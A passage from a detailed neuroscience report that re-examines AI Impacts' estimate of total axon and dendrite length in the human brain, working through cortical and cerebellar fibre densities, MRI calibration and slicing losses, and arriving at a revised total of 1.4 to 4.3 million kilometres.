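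The number of callosal fibres is less well established than its frequent repetition suggests. AI Impacts gives 200 to 250 million. Multiplying the callosum's average cross-section in Rosen and Halgren's sample, 689 square millimetres, by the two callosal densities gives 195 to 255 million. But Køster Rimvall, Riise and Pakkenberg (2018) counted only 90 million in 12 women without Alzheimer's disease, with an average age of 81, in *The total number of myelinated nerve fibers is reduced in corpus callosum*. A loss of 1% a year would reduce 250 million fibres at age 20 to about 135 million at 81. At that rate, age would explain much but not all of the difference.

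At the other extreme, the review *The Axon-Myelin Unit in Development and Degenerative Disease* puts the number at about 800 million. That many fibres wouldn't fit if they were as wide as the median in Ruthig and colleagues' sample, because they would need nearly 890 square millimetres even with no gaps between them.

If the 200 to 250 million fibres of the corpus callosum are each about 10 centimetres long, they total 20,000 to 25,000 kilometres. AI Impacts assumes that the tracts within the hemispheres contain about as many fibres, which gives roughly 50,000 kilometres for the long connections of the cerebrum. This is a third of the Danish total, and AI Impacts attributes most of the rest to the cerebellum and the structures below the cortex.

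This explanation can't be right, because Tang and colleagues removed the cerebellum and most of the brainstem before measuring, and measured only the white matter of the cerebral hemispheres. If their totals are roughly correct, the missing 100,000 kilometres must be inside the hemispheres, which must contain far more fibres than AI Impacts assumed.

### Turning an MRI map into a number of axons

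Rosen and Halgren's main result supports that conclusion. Diffusion MRI tracks the movement of water in the living brain. Water moves more easily along fibres than across them, and software joins the directions of easiest movement into lines, called streamlines, that show which areas are connected. The number of streamlines is only a relative measure, since it depends on the software and its settings, so Rosen and Halgren used the corpus callosum to convert it into a number of axons.

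They started from a map based on 1,065 people that divided the cortex into 360 areas. On average, 125 million streamlines joined the two hemispheres. They multiplied the area of each person's callosum by Aboitiz's axon density and got an average of about 260 million axons, or about two per streamline. They applied the same ratio to every other connection and got 2.43 billion axons between cortical areas, nearly ten times as many as cross the callosum.

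That is small compared with the cortex's roughly 11.5 billion pyramidal cells. It implies that fewer than 22% of these cells send an axon out of their own area, and about half of those axons only reach an adjacent area. The median connection between two areas had around 6,200 axons if they were in the same hemisphere and 1,300 if they were in opposite hemispheres. They estimated 58,000 axons between the core parts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which textbooks link to speaking and understanding language. In their commentary *The highways and byways of the brain*, Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022) call the numbers astoundingly small.

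Rosen and Halgren don't give a total length, but one can be calculated from their numbers. They multiplied the number of axons in each connection by the axons' length and by the cross-sectional area each one takes up, and found that the axons would fill 430 cubic centimetres. At 370 kilometres per cubic centimetre, that makes about 159,000 kilometres, with an average of 6.5 centimetres per axon. This total falls between Marner's totals for 20-year-old women and men, and the people scanned were also young adults. With Liewald's lower density, the total would be about 122,000 kilometres. The calculation is the nearest thing to an independent check on the Danish figure, because it uses different brains and a different method.

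The estimate's two main assumptions are that the number of streamlines rises in proportion to the number of axons, and that MRI detects connections within a hemisphere about as well as those between hemispheres. Comparisons with injected tracers in macaques show only a moderate correlation between streamlines and axons. Rosen and Halgren therefore claim only that the number for any single connection is probably right to within a factor of ten.

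The total is better constrained, because the axons have to fit into the brain. The 430 cubic centimetres are 96% of the white matter volume that MRI shows in the same people. This comparison tests the map whatever density is assumed, because a higher density means more axons but less space for each. However, only 4% of the volume is left for connections with deeper structures and for short, U-shaped fibres, which MRI detects poorly. Rosen and Halgren suggest that these short fibres occupy most of the boundary between grey and white matter, so the map probably overestimates the longer connections to some extent.

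They also repeated the analysis with another team's map of 972 of the same people. The main text reports 840 million axons between areas, about a third of the first result, of which 110 million cross the callosum. But the calibration should put the callosal count near 260 million whichever map they use. A caption in the supplement gives median connections 2.3 times as large as those in the main text. Multiplying the main text's counts by 2.3 gives about 250 million callosal axons and 1.9 billion in total, so the main text probably contains a scaling error, and the two maps agree much better than its figures suggest.

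## How long are the axons and dendrites inside grey matter?

AI Impacts attributes about 80% of the brain's fibre length to short, local fibres in grey matter. They are harder to measure than myelinated fibres because most have no dark sheath and many are too thin for a light microscope. The usual figures for their length come from a book about the mouse.

### Where the 4 kilometres come from

A cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 4 kilometres of axon and 456 metres of dendrite, according to Braitenberg and Schüz's *Cortex* (1998). The tissue came from mice, although AI Impacts describes the animals as rats. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons and synapses in a cubic millimeter of cortex* also gives the species as mouse and cites the book as its primary source.

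Braitenberg and Schüz started from electron microscope images of thin sections. On a randomly placed section, the share of the area that axons cover is, on average, the share of the volume that they fill. A fibre of diameter d has a cross-section of πd²/4, so

length density = share of volume / (πd² / 4).

BioNumbers lists the shares for mouse cortex. Axons fill 29.3% of the volume, dendrites 30.2%, and dendritic spines another 12%. (Spines are small outgrowths of the dendrites, and many synapses sit on them.) With the book's average axon diameter of 0.3 micrometres, the density is

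0.293 / (π × 0.3² / 4) ≈ 4.1 micrometres per cubic micrometre,

or 4.1 kilometres per cubic millimetre. The same formula gives 456 metres of dendrite if the average dendrite is 0.92 micrometres thick. Axons and dendrites fill nearly equal volumes, but the axons are about nine times as long because they are about a third as thick.

The diameter is the weak point of this estimate because the formula squares it, which magnifies any error. If the average axon were 0.33 micrometres thick rather than 0.3, the density would fall from 4.1 to 3.4 kilometres per cubic millimetre. Variation in thickness also causes error. If half of the axon length were 0.2 micrometres thick and the other half 0.4, the average diameter would still be 0.3. But the average cross-section would be 11% larger than that of a 0.3-micrometre fibre, so the formula would overstate the length by 11%.

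In *Density of Dendrites*, a chapter of the 1998 edition, Braitenberg and Schüz explain that for dendrites they compared electron microscopy with Golgi preparations, in which a silver stain blackens a few neurons and leaves the rest invisible. For axons they had a further staining method that doesn't work on dendrites.

### Tracing every fibre in a small block

Software can now avoid the diameter problem by following the fibres themselves. Motta, Berning and colleagues (2019), in *Dense connectomic reconstruction in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex*, traced nearly everything in a block from a 28-day-old mouse. The block measured 61.8 × 94.8 × 92.6 micrometres, less than a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and contained 2.69 metres of fibre. Of this, 1.79 metres were axon, which makes

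1.79 million micrometres / 542,500 cubic micrometres ≈ 3.3 kilometres per cubic millimetre.

That is about a fifth less than 4.1. The difference would disappear if the older calculation had used an average diameter of 0.34 micrometres, and ordinary variation between layers of the cortex might also account for it. Motta and colleagues also found 12.8 tracing errors per millimetre in ten randomly chosen axons, most of them breaks. Breaks distort the lengths of individual axons more than they distort the total, because when the software cuts an axon in two, it can still include both pieces in the sum.

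Dendrite length is harder to state because it depends on what the researcher includes. The block had 0.28 metres of dendrite shaft from cells whose bodies lay outside it, and 0.07 metres of fibre from the 89 neurons whose bodies lay inside. Together they make about 0.6 kilometres per cubic millimetre. The necks of the spines, the thin stalks that connect spines to the dendrite, add another 0.55 metres, or 1 kilometre per cubic millimetre. This may be why some estimates are about 400 metres of dendrite per cubic millimetre and others about 1 kilometre.

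Other animals have similar densities.

| Tissue | Axon, km per mm³ | Dendrite without spines, km per mm³ |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, Braitenberg and Schüz | 4.1 | 0.46 |
| Mouse cortex, layer 4, Motta and colleagues | 3.3 | about 0.6 |
| Cat visual cortex | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| Macaque prefrontal cortex | not given | 0.35 |
| Brain of a fly larva | 1.5–4.0 | not given |

*Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization*, which compares cortical tissue across species, gives the cat densities and the two estimates behind the macaque density. Those estimates are 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre and 3.5 millimetres of dendrite per neuron. The macaque density is their product, so it is less direct than the others. The larva density comes from *An Integrated Micro- and Macroarchitectural Analysis of the Drosophila Brain*. It is surprising that a fly larva's density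 is even roughly similar to a cat's, and this suggests that length density depends mainly on how thin axons can be and how tightly they pack.

The MICrONS project's reconstruction, the largest of mouse cortex, adds surprisingly little to this comparison. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a block of 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetres with 524 million synapses. The Allen Institute's press release, *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain*, puts the block's axons at four kilometres. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* gives the same length in miles, 2.5, but doesn't explain how it was obtained.

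Four kilometres of axon in 0.93 cubic millimetres is a density of 4.3 kilometres per cubic millimetre, very close to the textbook value. The match is good evidence for that value only if somebody got the four kilometres by adding up the traced axons, rather than by relying on the textbook. Some sources instead give 5.4 kilometres of wiring for the same block. That figure may include dendrites, since at the densities Motta and colleagues found, dendritic shafts and spine necks would add about 1.4 kilometres.

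### From density to length per neuron

Dividing the axon in a cubic millimetre by the neurons in it gives a length per neuron. In *Comparison Between the Densities of Neurons, Synapses and Axons*, a chapter of the first edition (1991), Braitenberg and Schüz put the number of neurons at 92,000:

4 kilometres / 92,000 ≈ 43 millimetres of axon

456 metres / 92,000 ≈ 5 millimetres of dendrite.

They called the axon length surprising because direct measurements on Golgi-stained cells had given less than half that length, and some had given much less. *Length of the Axonal Ramification of Individual Neurons* reports single axons of 2.7, 4.7 and 6 millimetres for pyramidal cells, and of 10.2 and 17 millimetres for stellate cells, which are smaller neurons with mostly local branches. A larger correction factor raises the longest pyramidal axon only to 7 millimetres.

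Their explanation was that many pyramidal axons leave the grey matter, travel through the white matter and re-enter the cortex elsewhere, where they may branch extensively. The Golgi stain rarely reaches those distant branches, and when it does, nothing in the preparation connects them to their cell. An anatomist who measures the stained cell therefore misses them, but the 4 kilometres includes them.

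AI Impacts quotes the book's lengths per neuron as 10 to 40 millimetres of axon and 4 millimetres of dendrite, and says it isn't clear how Braitenberg and Schüz got them. Dividing the axon length in a cubic millimetre by the number of neurons in it gives the 40 millimetres, but getting 10 that way would require 400,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. The lower figure was probably measured on Golgi-stained cells, though this is a guess.

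The result also depends on which piece of cortex the neurons are counted in. The block that Motta and colleagues traced had 89 cell bodies, or 164,000 per cubic millimetre. Dividing its fibre by 89 gives about 20 millimetres of axon and 4 of dendrite per neuron. The axon density was only a fifth lower than in the book, but the axon length per neuron was less than half the book's figure.

Some of the axon in a piece of cortex belongs to neurons outside the cortex. *Complete morphologies of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons in the mouse* describes an extreme example, cells at the base of the forebrain that send axons throughout the cortex and release acetylcholine there. The researchers fully traced four of these cells and found axons 11 to 49 centimetres long. They also estimated the average length by dividing total axon length by the number of cells. An earlier study had put the total for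 these axons in the mouse cortex at 1,300 metres, and published counts of 4,500 and 6,632 cells gave averages of 29 and 20 centimetres. Using measured densities of 0.020 and 0.044 kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre instead, they got 33 to 107 centimetres. Tracing and division agree to within a factor of two or three, which is about as close as one can expect with only four traced cells.

At those densities, this small group of outside cells supplies between half a percent and one percent of all the axon in mouse cortex. The 43 millimetres is therefore a ratio of total axon length to the number of cell bodies, and no neuron has to have an axon of that length.

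### What the knife removes

*Modelling brain-wide neuronal morphology via rooted Cayley trees* analyses tracings of whole mouse neurons from across the brain and reports an average axon length of about 60 millimetres. This is somewhat more than the 43 millimetres obtained earlier, as expected, because it includes the parts of an axon that run outside the cortex. But the paper also reports only about 1 millimetre of dendrite per neuron, a fifth of the length obtained by division. Either the dendrite tracings are incomplete or these neurons aren't typical of the cortex.

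Human neurons are a different matter, because researchers usually trace them in slices or stained sections, and a slice cuts off whatever extends beyond it. Suppose a neuron's fibres fill a ball of radius R evenly, and the cell body is in the middle of a slice of thickness 2h. If the ball is wider than the slice, the share of the fibre that stays in the slice is

1.5 × (h/R) − 0.5 × (h/R)³.

If a neuron's branches evenly filled a ball around its cell body, a slice 300 micrometres thick would keep 91% of the length of dendrites that reach 200 micrometres from the cell body, but only 44% for an axon whose branches reach 500 micrometres. It would also lose any axon branch that goes to another area. Real neurons don't fill a ball evenly, but *Axonal and dendritic density field estimation from incomplete single-slice neuronal reconstructions* found the same pattern in 11 pyramidal neurons from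 300-micrometre slices of rat cortex. The neurons had an obvious build-up of fibre ends at the cut surfaces, and estimating the missing parts changed the results for axons far more than for dendrites.

Electron microscopy has the same problem when the block is small. Bae and colleagues mention a block of rat cortex, 274 micrometres across at its narrowest, in which the local axons of 22 neurons averaged 550 micrometres. In their own, much larger block, the longest axon of an excitatory neuron (one that makes its targets more active) was 18.9 millimetres, and one inhibitory neuron had an axon of 32.3 millimetres. According to Bae and colleagues, the human sample that Shapson-Coe and colleagues reconstructed measures up to 3 by 2 millimetres but is only 150 micrometres thick, so it includes every layer of the cortex but very few whole neurons. By the formula above, it would keep 22% of an axon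 with a radius of 500 micrometres.

AI Impacts took its human lengths from NeuroMorpho.org, an online collection of traced neurons. It found 2,130 human pyramidal cells, with an average of 3.4 millimetres of dendrite. Only 243 of them had any axon on record. Those axons averaged 11.5 millimetres, but they fell into two groups, stumps of around 0.1 millimetres and longer axons of around 20 millimetres. The average therefore depends mostly on how many stumps are in the collection.

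AI Impacts sensibly preferred 20 millimetres, and was reassured that this fell within the range of 10 to 40 millimetres for the mouse. The agreement should have been worrying, because if an incomplete human axon is as long as a complete mouse axon, complete human axons are probably considerably longer. The paper on brain-wide tracings also describes human axons as much longer than those of mice.

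### Do the mouse figures apply to human cortex?

Human cortex has far fewer neurons per cubic millimetre than mouse cortex, so the mouse figures for fibre length per cubic millimetre and per neuron can't both apply to humans. If the length per cubic millimetre is the same, each human neuron must have more fibre. AI Impacts assumed instead that the length per neuron is the same, which means human cortex must have much less fibre per cubic millimetre.

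Braitenberg and Schüz would have expected the opposite. In *Density of Neurons* they write that neurons are less densely packed in larger brains because the neurons themselves are larger, while the density of synapses hardly changes. With the 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre that *Of mice and men* gives for human temporal cortex, the mouse's length densities make

4 kilometres / 25,700 ≈ 156 millimetres of axon

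456 metres / 25,700 ≈ 18 millimetres of dendrite.

The study also found that human pyramidal cells in the upper layers have significantly more dendritic branches than those of mice, which is consistent with human dendrites being longer. But neither this finding nor the similarity between mouse and cat shows that length density is constant across species.

The human sample is a better test because we know that axons without myelin filled 40% of it. Calculating their length also requires their average thickness, so the table shows the result for three assumed values. The last column gives the length per neuron, based on the 16,087 neurons in the sample.

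| Assumed average axon diameter | Axon per mm³ | Axon per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 µm, as in the mouse | 5.7 km | 35 cm |
| 0.4 µm | 3.2 km | 20 cm |
| 0.5 µm | 2.0 km | 13 cm |

If neurons averaged only 20 millimetres of axon each, the sample would contain 0.32 kilometres of axon. To fill 40% of the volume, those axons would have to be 1.3 micrometres thick on average, which is thicker than most dendrites. This seems to rule out an average of 20 millimetres, at least for this piece of tissue.

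Counting synapses gives a lower estimate. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average interval between them along an axon gives the total axon length. BioNumbers' figures for the mouse, 4 kilometres of axon and 700 million synapses, imply an interval of 5.7 micrometres. The interval was about 4.5 micrometres in the block that Motta and colleagues traced, and 7.6 in the longest excitatory axon that Bae and colleagues measured. The human sample has about 150 million synapses, so intervals of 4.5 to 7.6 micrometres would give only 0.7 to 1.1 kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre, or 4 to 7 centimetres per neuron.

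The two approaches disagree by a factor of two to eight. The difference could arise because human axons are thicker than mouse axons or form synapses further apart, or because the software missed many synapses. The synapse count is about a fifth of the mouse value, which conflicts with the view that synapse density hardly changes between species. Even the lowest result is twice as much axon per neuron as AI Impacts assumed.

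Dendrites lead to a similar conclusion. They filled 26% of the human sample. If they were 1 micrometre thick, roughly the value for mice, cats and macaques, there would be 330 metres of dendrite per cubic millimetre, or about 21 millimetres per neuron. At 1.5 micrometres, there would be 9 millimetres per neuron. The database average of 3.4 millimetres would require an average thickness of 2.5 micrometres, or still about 2 micrometres if the 26% includes spines and they make up the same share of it as in the mouse.

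Anatomists have long measured human dendrites in Golgi preparations, as Jacobs, Schall and colleagues did in *Regional Dendritic and Spine Variation in Human Cerebral Cortex*. These measurements are useful for comparing regions, because every region loses branches in roughly the same way, but the missing branches make them less suitable for estimating absolute length. Braitenberg and Schüz note in *Length of the Dendritic Trees* that Golgi preparations show a satisfactory dendritic tree far more often than they show both a complete dendritic tree and its axon, so dendrites are easier to measure than axons.

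These human estimates all come from one patient's tissue, in which neurons were unusually sparse. If 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre is more typical, and fibre density is the same, every length per neuron calculated from the sample would fall by more than a third. This would leave the lowest axon estimate at 26 millimetres, still above 20 but not by much.

### Granule cells and their neighbours

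The cerebellum is simpler in one respect, since nearly all of its neurons are granule cells and each has the same plain shape. AI Impacts adds up the parts:

6 mm of crossbar + 0.6 mm of rising axon + 0.045 mm of dendrite ≈ 6.6 mm.

Anatomists call the crossbar a parallel fibre because the crossbars of neighbouring cells run side by side. It makes up 90% of the total, so the estimate is about as reliable as the figure used for the crossbar's length. AI Impacts gives that figure, 6 millimetres, as an average but doesn't name the species. An estimate for people needs the human length, and evidence from the cortex gives reason not to assume that fibres are equally long in large and small brains.

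The other two parts are much shorter. AI Impacts found no direct measurement of the rising axon, so it reasoned that the axon can't be longer than the thickness of the cerebellar cortex, 1.18 millimetres, and used about half of that. Using the full thickness would raise the total by only 9%. The dendrites total 0.045 millimetres if a cell has three and 0.075 millimetres if it has five.

We can't use the available space to determine whether a human parallel fibre is 6 millimetres long or 12, because either length would fit easily. A gram of human cerebellum has about 450 million neurons, which leaves roughly 2,200 cubic micrometres for each. If the axon is 0.2 micrometres thick (an assumed value), 6.6 millimetres of it would fill 207 cubic micrometres, or 9% of that space. An axon twice as long would fill 19%.

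Purkinje cells have much larger dendritic trees than granule cells. AI Impacts allows about 10 millimetres of fibre for each Purkinje cell, which it calls a rough guess from the cell's size. Even if that guess is far too low, it has little effect on the average fibre length per neuron in the cerebellum, because the cerebellum has 69 billion neurons and only 28 million Purkinje cells, or about 2,500 neurons for every Purkinje cell. If each Purkinje cell had 100 millimetres of dendrite, that would add 0.04 millimetres per neuron, less than the dendrites of a single granule cell.

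The small stellate and basket cells add more uncertainty because there are more of them. AI Impacts assigns each cell 4 millimetres, which is also a guess.

### How much of the space should wiring take up?

Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens assumed that evolution has kept the delays between neurons as short as possible, and from this predicted the share of grey matter that axons and dendrites should fill. Thicker axons conduct faster, but they take up more room and push the cells further apart, which makes every axon longer. The delay is therefore shortest at an intermediate thickness.

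A short calculation finds the optimum. Let V be the total volume and W the volume of the wiring, while the volume of everything else stays fixed. The distance between cells grows as V^(1/3). If the number of wires is fixed, each wire's cross-section is proportional to W / V^(1/3), and its diameter to the square root of that. In an axon without myelin, speed grows with the square root of the diameter. Dividing distance by speed gives

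delay ∝ V^(5/12) / W^(1/4),

which is smallest when W/V = (1/4) / (5/12) = 3/5. Wiring should therefore fill 60% of the tissue. For dendrites, in which signals fade with distance, the same calculation gives the same share, because the distance a signal can travel also grows with the square root of the diameter.

In the mouse, axons and dendrites, not counting spines, fill 29.3 + 30.2 = 59.5% of the cortex, almost exactly the predicted share. In the human sample, they fill 40 + 26 = 66% of a total that excludes myelin and the fluid between cells. That figure may also include spines, so it is close enough to be consistent with the prediction.

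*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex* reports that axons and dendrites each take up about a third of the volume in both the mouse and the cat, and suggests economical wiring as a possible reason. Not every figure for the cat is independent evidence, because the cross-species comparison behind the cat densities above calculated axon volume from a measured length and the average axon diameter of the mouse.

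The theory is of little use for checking lengths because it predicts a volume, and the same volume can hold one kilometre of axon 0.6 micrometres thick or four kilometres 0.3 micrometres thick. It could be used to rule out combinations of length and thickness that would fill far too much or too little of the tissue. For example, 20 millimetres of axon per human neuron, at the thickness of mouse axons, would fill only about 2% of the cortex.

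## What does the wiring of the whole brain add up to?

AI Impacts nevertheless used 20 millimetres in the most explicit public attempt to add up all the fibre in a human brain. Tegan McCaslin, who did the research, estimated the total at about 850,000 kilometres, with a range of 760,000 to 920,000. Roughly 80% of this is short-range fibre in grey matter, and the rest is long myelinated axons. In a companion post, McCaslin (2018) describes expecting the work to take an afternoon and having doubts by the fortieth hour. McCaslin also asks readers to report mistakes. They can check the estimate fairly easily because its footnotes contain nearly every multiplication.

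A billion neurons with 1 millimetre of fibre each have 1,000 kilometres between them. The table rebuilds the estimate on that basis.

| Fibre | Multiplication | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex, first method: all neurons | 16 billion × (10 + 4) mm | 224,000 km |
| Cortex, second method: pyramidal cells | 10.5–13.6 billion × (20 + 3) mm | 242,000–313,000 km |
| Cortex, second method: stellate cells | 2.4–5.5 billion × 4 mm | 10,000–22,000 km |
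| Cerebellum: granule cells | 50 billion × 6.645 mm | 332,000 km |
| Cerebellum: stellate cells | 8.5–13 billion × 4 mm | 34,000–52,000 km |
| Cerebellum: basket cells | 3.25–5 billion × 4 mm | 13,000–20,000 km |
| Cerebellum: Purkinje cells | 0.6–1 billion × 10 mm | 6,000–10,000 km |
| Cerebellum: Golgi cells | 0.6–1 billion × 4 mm | 2,000–4,000 km |
| Myelinated fibres | the Danish measurements | 150,000–180,000 km |

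The two methods for the cortex are alternatives. AI Impacts took the low end from the first and the high end from the second, which gives 220,000 to 320,000 kilometres. The cerebellar lines add up to 390,000 to 420,000. The totals are then

low: 220,000 + 390,000 + 150,000 = 760,000 km

high: 320,000 + 420,000 + 180,000 = 920,000 km.

The arithmetic is correct, but several of the inputs are not.

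### Mistakes that hardly matter

AI Impacts sometimes says the cortical fibre densities come from rats rather than mice, which doesn't change any of the numbers. It also says the cortex makes up 82% of the brain's volume, but that figure includes the white matter beneath the cortex. The error would nearly double an estimate based on volume, but this calculation multiplies by the number of neurons instead.

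The claim that axons in white matter often share a myelin sheath is wrong, because each sheath in the brain surrounds one axon. Ruthig and colleagues relied on this when they took the inner diameter of the sheath as the diameter of the axon. If axons did share sheaths, the Danish researchers would have missed some axon length, because they counted sheaths. But AI Impacts made no correction for shared sheaths, so the mistake doesn't affect the total.

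The number of Purkinje cells is wrong by a much larger factor. AI Impacts assumes 0.6 to 1 billion, while Walløe and colleagues give 28 million. *On the number of Purkinje cells in the human cerebellum* (1989) reports an average of 14.8 million in four women aged 71 to 93. The assumed number is therefore about 20 to 70 times too high. It seems to come from a remainder rather than a count, because AI Impacts took the 13 to 20 billion cerebellar neurons left after the granule cells and divided them among the other types by rough proportions. Correcting the mistake leaves 28 million cells with 10 millimetres of fibre each, or 280 kilometres, and lowers the whole-brain total by only about 1%.

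AI Impacts used a figure of 50 billion granule cells, although the study behind the 86 billion figure found 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum. This gap has a limited effect on the total because the calculation still includes the leftover neurons, mostly with 4 millimetres of fibre each, and counting one as a granule cell adds only 2.6 millimetres. If all 69 billion were granule cells, the cerebellum would have about 455,000 kilometres of fibre, or 35,000 to 65,000 kilometres more than AI Impacts calculated.

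Another mistake doesn't change the total but removes a reason for trusting it. AI Impacts put the long connections of the cerebrum at about 50,000 kilometres, or 14% of the cerebrum's wiring, and found it reassuring that this was close to the 20% for the whole brain. However, the Danish researchers measured only the white matter of the cerebral hemispheres, so all 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres belong to the cerebrum. With the estimate's own figures for short fibres, the cerebrum's share becomes 36 to 41%, which is no longer close to 20%.

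### Two answers for one cortex

The input that matters most is the length of fibre per cortical neuron. AI Impacts quotes a range of 10 to 40 millimetres of axon, plus 4 of dendrite, from Braitenberg and Schüz's book on the mouse cortex. The two ends of that range give

16 billion × (10 + 4) mm = 224,000 km

16 billion × (40 + 4) mm = 704,000 km.

According to the text, the cortex contains "at least" 220,000 kilometres. The summary table uses this minimum as the low end of the range, takes the high end from the traced human cells, and leaves out the 704,000. Including it would have extended the whole-brain range to about 1.3 million kilometres. It would also have weakened the argument that two different methods gave similar answers, because they agree only when the bottom of the range is used.

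The same book also allows a calculation that doesn't involve neurons at all. It gives about 4 kilometres of axon and 0.456 kilometres of dendrite per cubic millimetre, or 4.46 kilometres of fibre altogether. The lobe volumes that Walløe and colleagues list for men add up to 514 cubic centimetres of cortical grey matter, which is 514,000 cubic millimetres:

514,000 mm³ × 4.46 km per mm³ ≈ 2.3 million km.

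For women, with 437 cubic centimetres, the result is about 1.9 million. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* uses a larger volume for human grey matter, 572 cubic centimetres, which would give 2.6 million.

So one book about mice gives either 224,000 kilometres or 2.3 million for the same human cortex. The factor of ten between them has three parts:

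- Choosing 10 millimetres of axon instead of 40 lowers the total by a factor of 44/14, or 3.1.
- Human neurons are further apart. Sixteen billion neurons in 514,000 cubic millimetres is about 31,000 per cubic millimetre, compared with 92,000 in the book's mice, which is a factor of 3.0.
- Dividing the book's 4.46 kilometres by its 92,000 neurons gives 48 millimetres per neuron and not 44, which accounts for the last factor of 1.1.

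The second factor depends on which mouse figure carries over to people, the fibre per neuron or the fibre per cubic millimetre.

AI Impacts notes that small animals have 3 to 10 times as many neurons per cubic millimetre as large ones, but it considers only the extra room that the cell bodies take up, and concludes that fibre density should be nearly the same in small and large brains. If so, each human neuron must have 3 to 10 times as much fibre as a mouse neuron, and the estimate should have multiplied its 14 millimetres by the same factor.

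The lower total also fails a simple check. Dividing 224,000 kilometres by 514,000 cubic millimetres gives 0.44 kilometres of fibre per cubic millimetre. That is slightly less than the book gives for dendrites alone, so it leaves no length for axons.

Another practical advantage of the volume calculation is that the volume of grey matter is much easier to measure than the number of neurons. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found about 10 billion neurons in the cortical grey matter of Brazilians, while the Danish averages were 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men, so any total based on neurons depends on which count is used.

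### Is human cortex as full of fibre as mouse cortex?

The case for using volume is that cortical tissue seems to have much the same composition in every mammal. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* found no significant trend with brain size in the share of cortical volume filled by axons or by dendrites. The evidence for axons is thin because it covers only four species, none of them human, and their shares range from 28% in the cat to 47% in the rat and rabbit. But Shapson-Coe and colleagues later found a share of 40% for unmyelinated axons in human cortex, which is within that range.

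Equal shares of volume mean equal lengths only if the fibres are equally thick. *Of mice and men* offers a more direct comparison for dendrites, and reports nearly the same length per cubic millimetre in both species. The researchers divided the number of synapses in a cubic millimetre by the number of synapses per micrometre of dendrite:

human: 1.18 billion / 0.88 per µm ≈ 1,340 metres

mouse: 2.66 billion / 2.15 per µm ≈ 1,240 metres.

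Their traced neurons don't support this. The average neuron had 11.6 millimetres of dendrite in humans and 5.5 in mice. Multiplying these lengths by the neuron densities in the same paper gives about 300 metres of dendrite per cubic millimetre in humans and 760 in mice. Slicing tissue removes more dendrite from large neurons than from small ones, which could explain some of the gap. But to explain all of it, the human dendrites would have to be about two and a half times as long as the researchers measured. I would therefore treat equal density as only a reasonable guess.

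The synapse count in that calculation is also a problem, because it is eight times the roughly 150 million per cubic millimetre in Shapson-Coe and colleagues' sample. Missed synapses probably don't explain the difference. When the researchers checked a selection of axons by hand, the software had missed 11% of excitatory and 35% of inhibitory synapses, but correcting for all its errors raised the total only to about 153 million. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* uses a third figure for human temporal cortex, 423 million, which covers only the mainly excitatory type of synapse.

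Axon length calculated from synapses is correspondingly uncertain, so this method can't settle the question. With synapses spaced as in the mouse, 150 million per cubic millimetre implied 0.7 to 1.1 kilometres of axon in that volume, but 1.18 billion would need 5.3 to 9.0 kilometres.

The mouse density may itself be too low. Turegano-Lopez, de las Pozas and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing nerve fibers with volume electron microscopy to quantitatively analyze brain connectivity*, traced every fibre in small blocks of mouse tissue, using sharper images than Motta and colleagues. They found 7.5 kilometres per cubic millimetre in layer 3 of the somatosensory cortex and 9.4 in layer 1, about twice the textbook value. Their densities are higher partly because they chose tissue without cell bodies or blood vessels. These take up about 11% of the human sample, and allowing for that share reduces the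 layer 3 density to 6.7.

Each block was also tiny, around 500 cubic micrometres, the volume of a single cell body 10 micrometres across. In layer 3, thin fibres that formed no synapses inside the block made up 31% of the length. Most of them ran vertically, so the block may have happened to include a bundle. Without those fibres the density is 5.2, much closer to the older figures.

Neurons traced in full give another reason to doubt the 10 to 20 millimetres of axon in the AI Impacts estimate. *A platform for brain-wide imaging and reconstruction of individual neurons* describes five cortical neurons with 24 to 121 millimetres of axon each, and more than 300 millimetres in total. In *Multi-Scale Light-Sheet Fluorescence Microscopy for Fast Whole Brain Imaging*, ten neurons from the prefrontal cortex averaged 95 millimetres. All 15 had distant targets, and much of their axon lay outside the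 cortex, so they aren't a fair sample. But they came from mice, and human axons have to cover longer distances.

Counting fibre by cortical neuron also leaves out axons that enter the cortex from elsewhere. *Complete morphologies of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons in the mouse* estimates that people have about 435,000 of these neurons, each with about 107 metres of axon in the cortex. Those axons would total about 47,000 kilometres, equal to a fifth of the lower cortical total.

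### The cerebellum

In the cerebellum, the main uncertainties are how many granule cells there are and how long their axons are. The table uses 6.6 millimetres of axon per cell and three different cell counts. The last column is the total length divided by 138 cubic centimetres, the average cerebellar volume that *Granule cell and Purkinje cell number in human cerebella* reports for three young men.

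| Granule cells | Source of the count | Total length | Length per mm³ of cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | AI Impacts | 330,000 km | 2.4 km |
| 69 billion | Azevedo and colleagues, all cerebellar neurons | 455,000 km | 3.3 km |
| 101 billion | Andersen and colleagues | 667,000 km | 4.8 km |

All three densities are plausible compared with the 4.46 kilometres for mouse cortex, so this comparison can't show which count is right. The volume includes white matter, so the density in the grey matter must be somewhat higher. The axon length could matter as much as the count. With 69 billion cells, each extra millimetre on the T-shaped axon's crossbar adds 69,000 kilometres, and doubling the crossbar from 6 to 12 millimetres would bring the total to about 870,000 kilometres.

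### A revised total

The totals in the next table are this report's own, worked out from the inputs discussed so far, with cortical fibre calculated by volume. No published source gives them.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical grey matter | 437,000 mm³ × 2.3 km = 1.0 million km | 514,000 mm³ × 4.46 km = 2.3 million km | 514,000 mm³ × 6.7 km = 3.4 million km |
| Granule cells of the cerebellum | 0.33 million km | 0.46 million km | 0.67 million km |
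| Myelinated fibres of the cerebrum | 0.08 million km (woman of 80) | 0.13 million km (man of 50) | 0.18 million km (man of 20) |
| Total | 1.4 million km | 2.9 million km | 4.3 million km |

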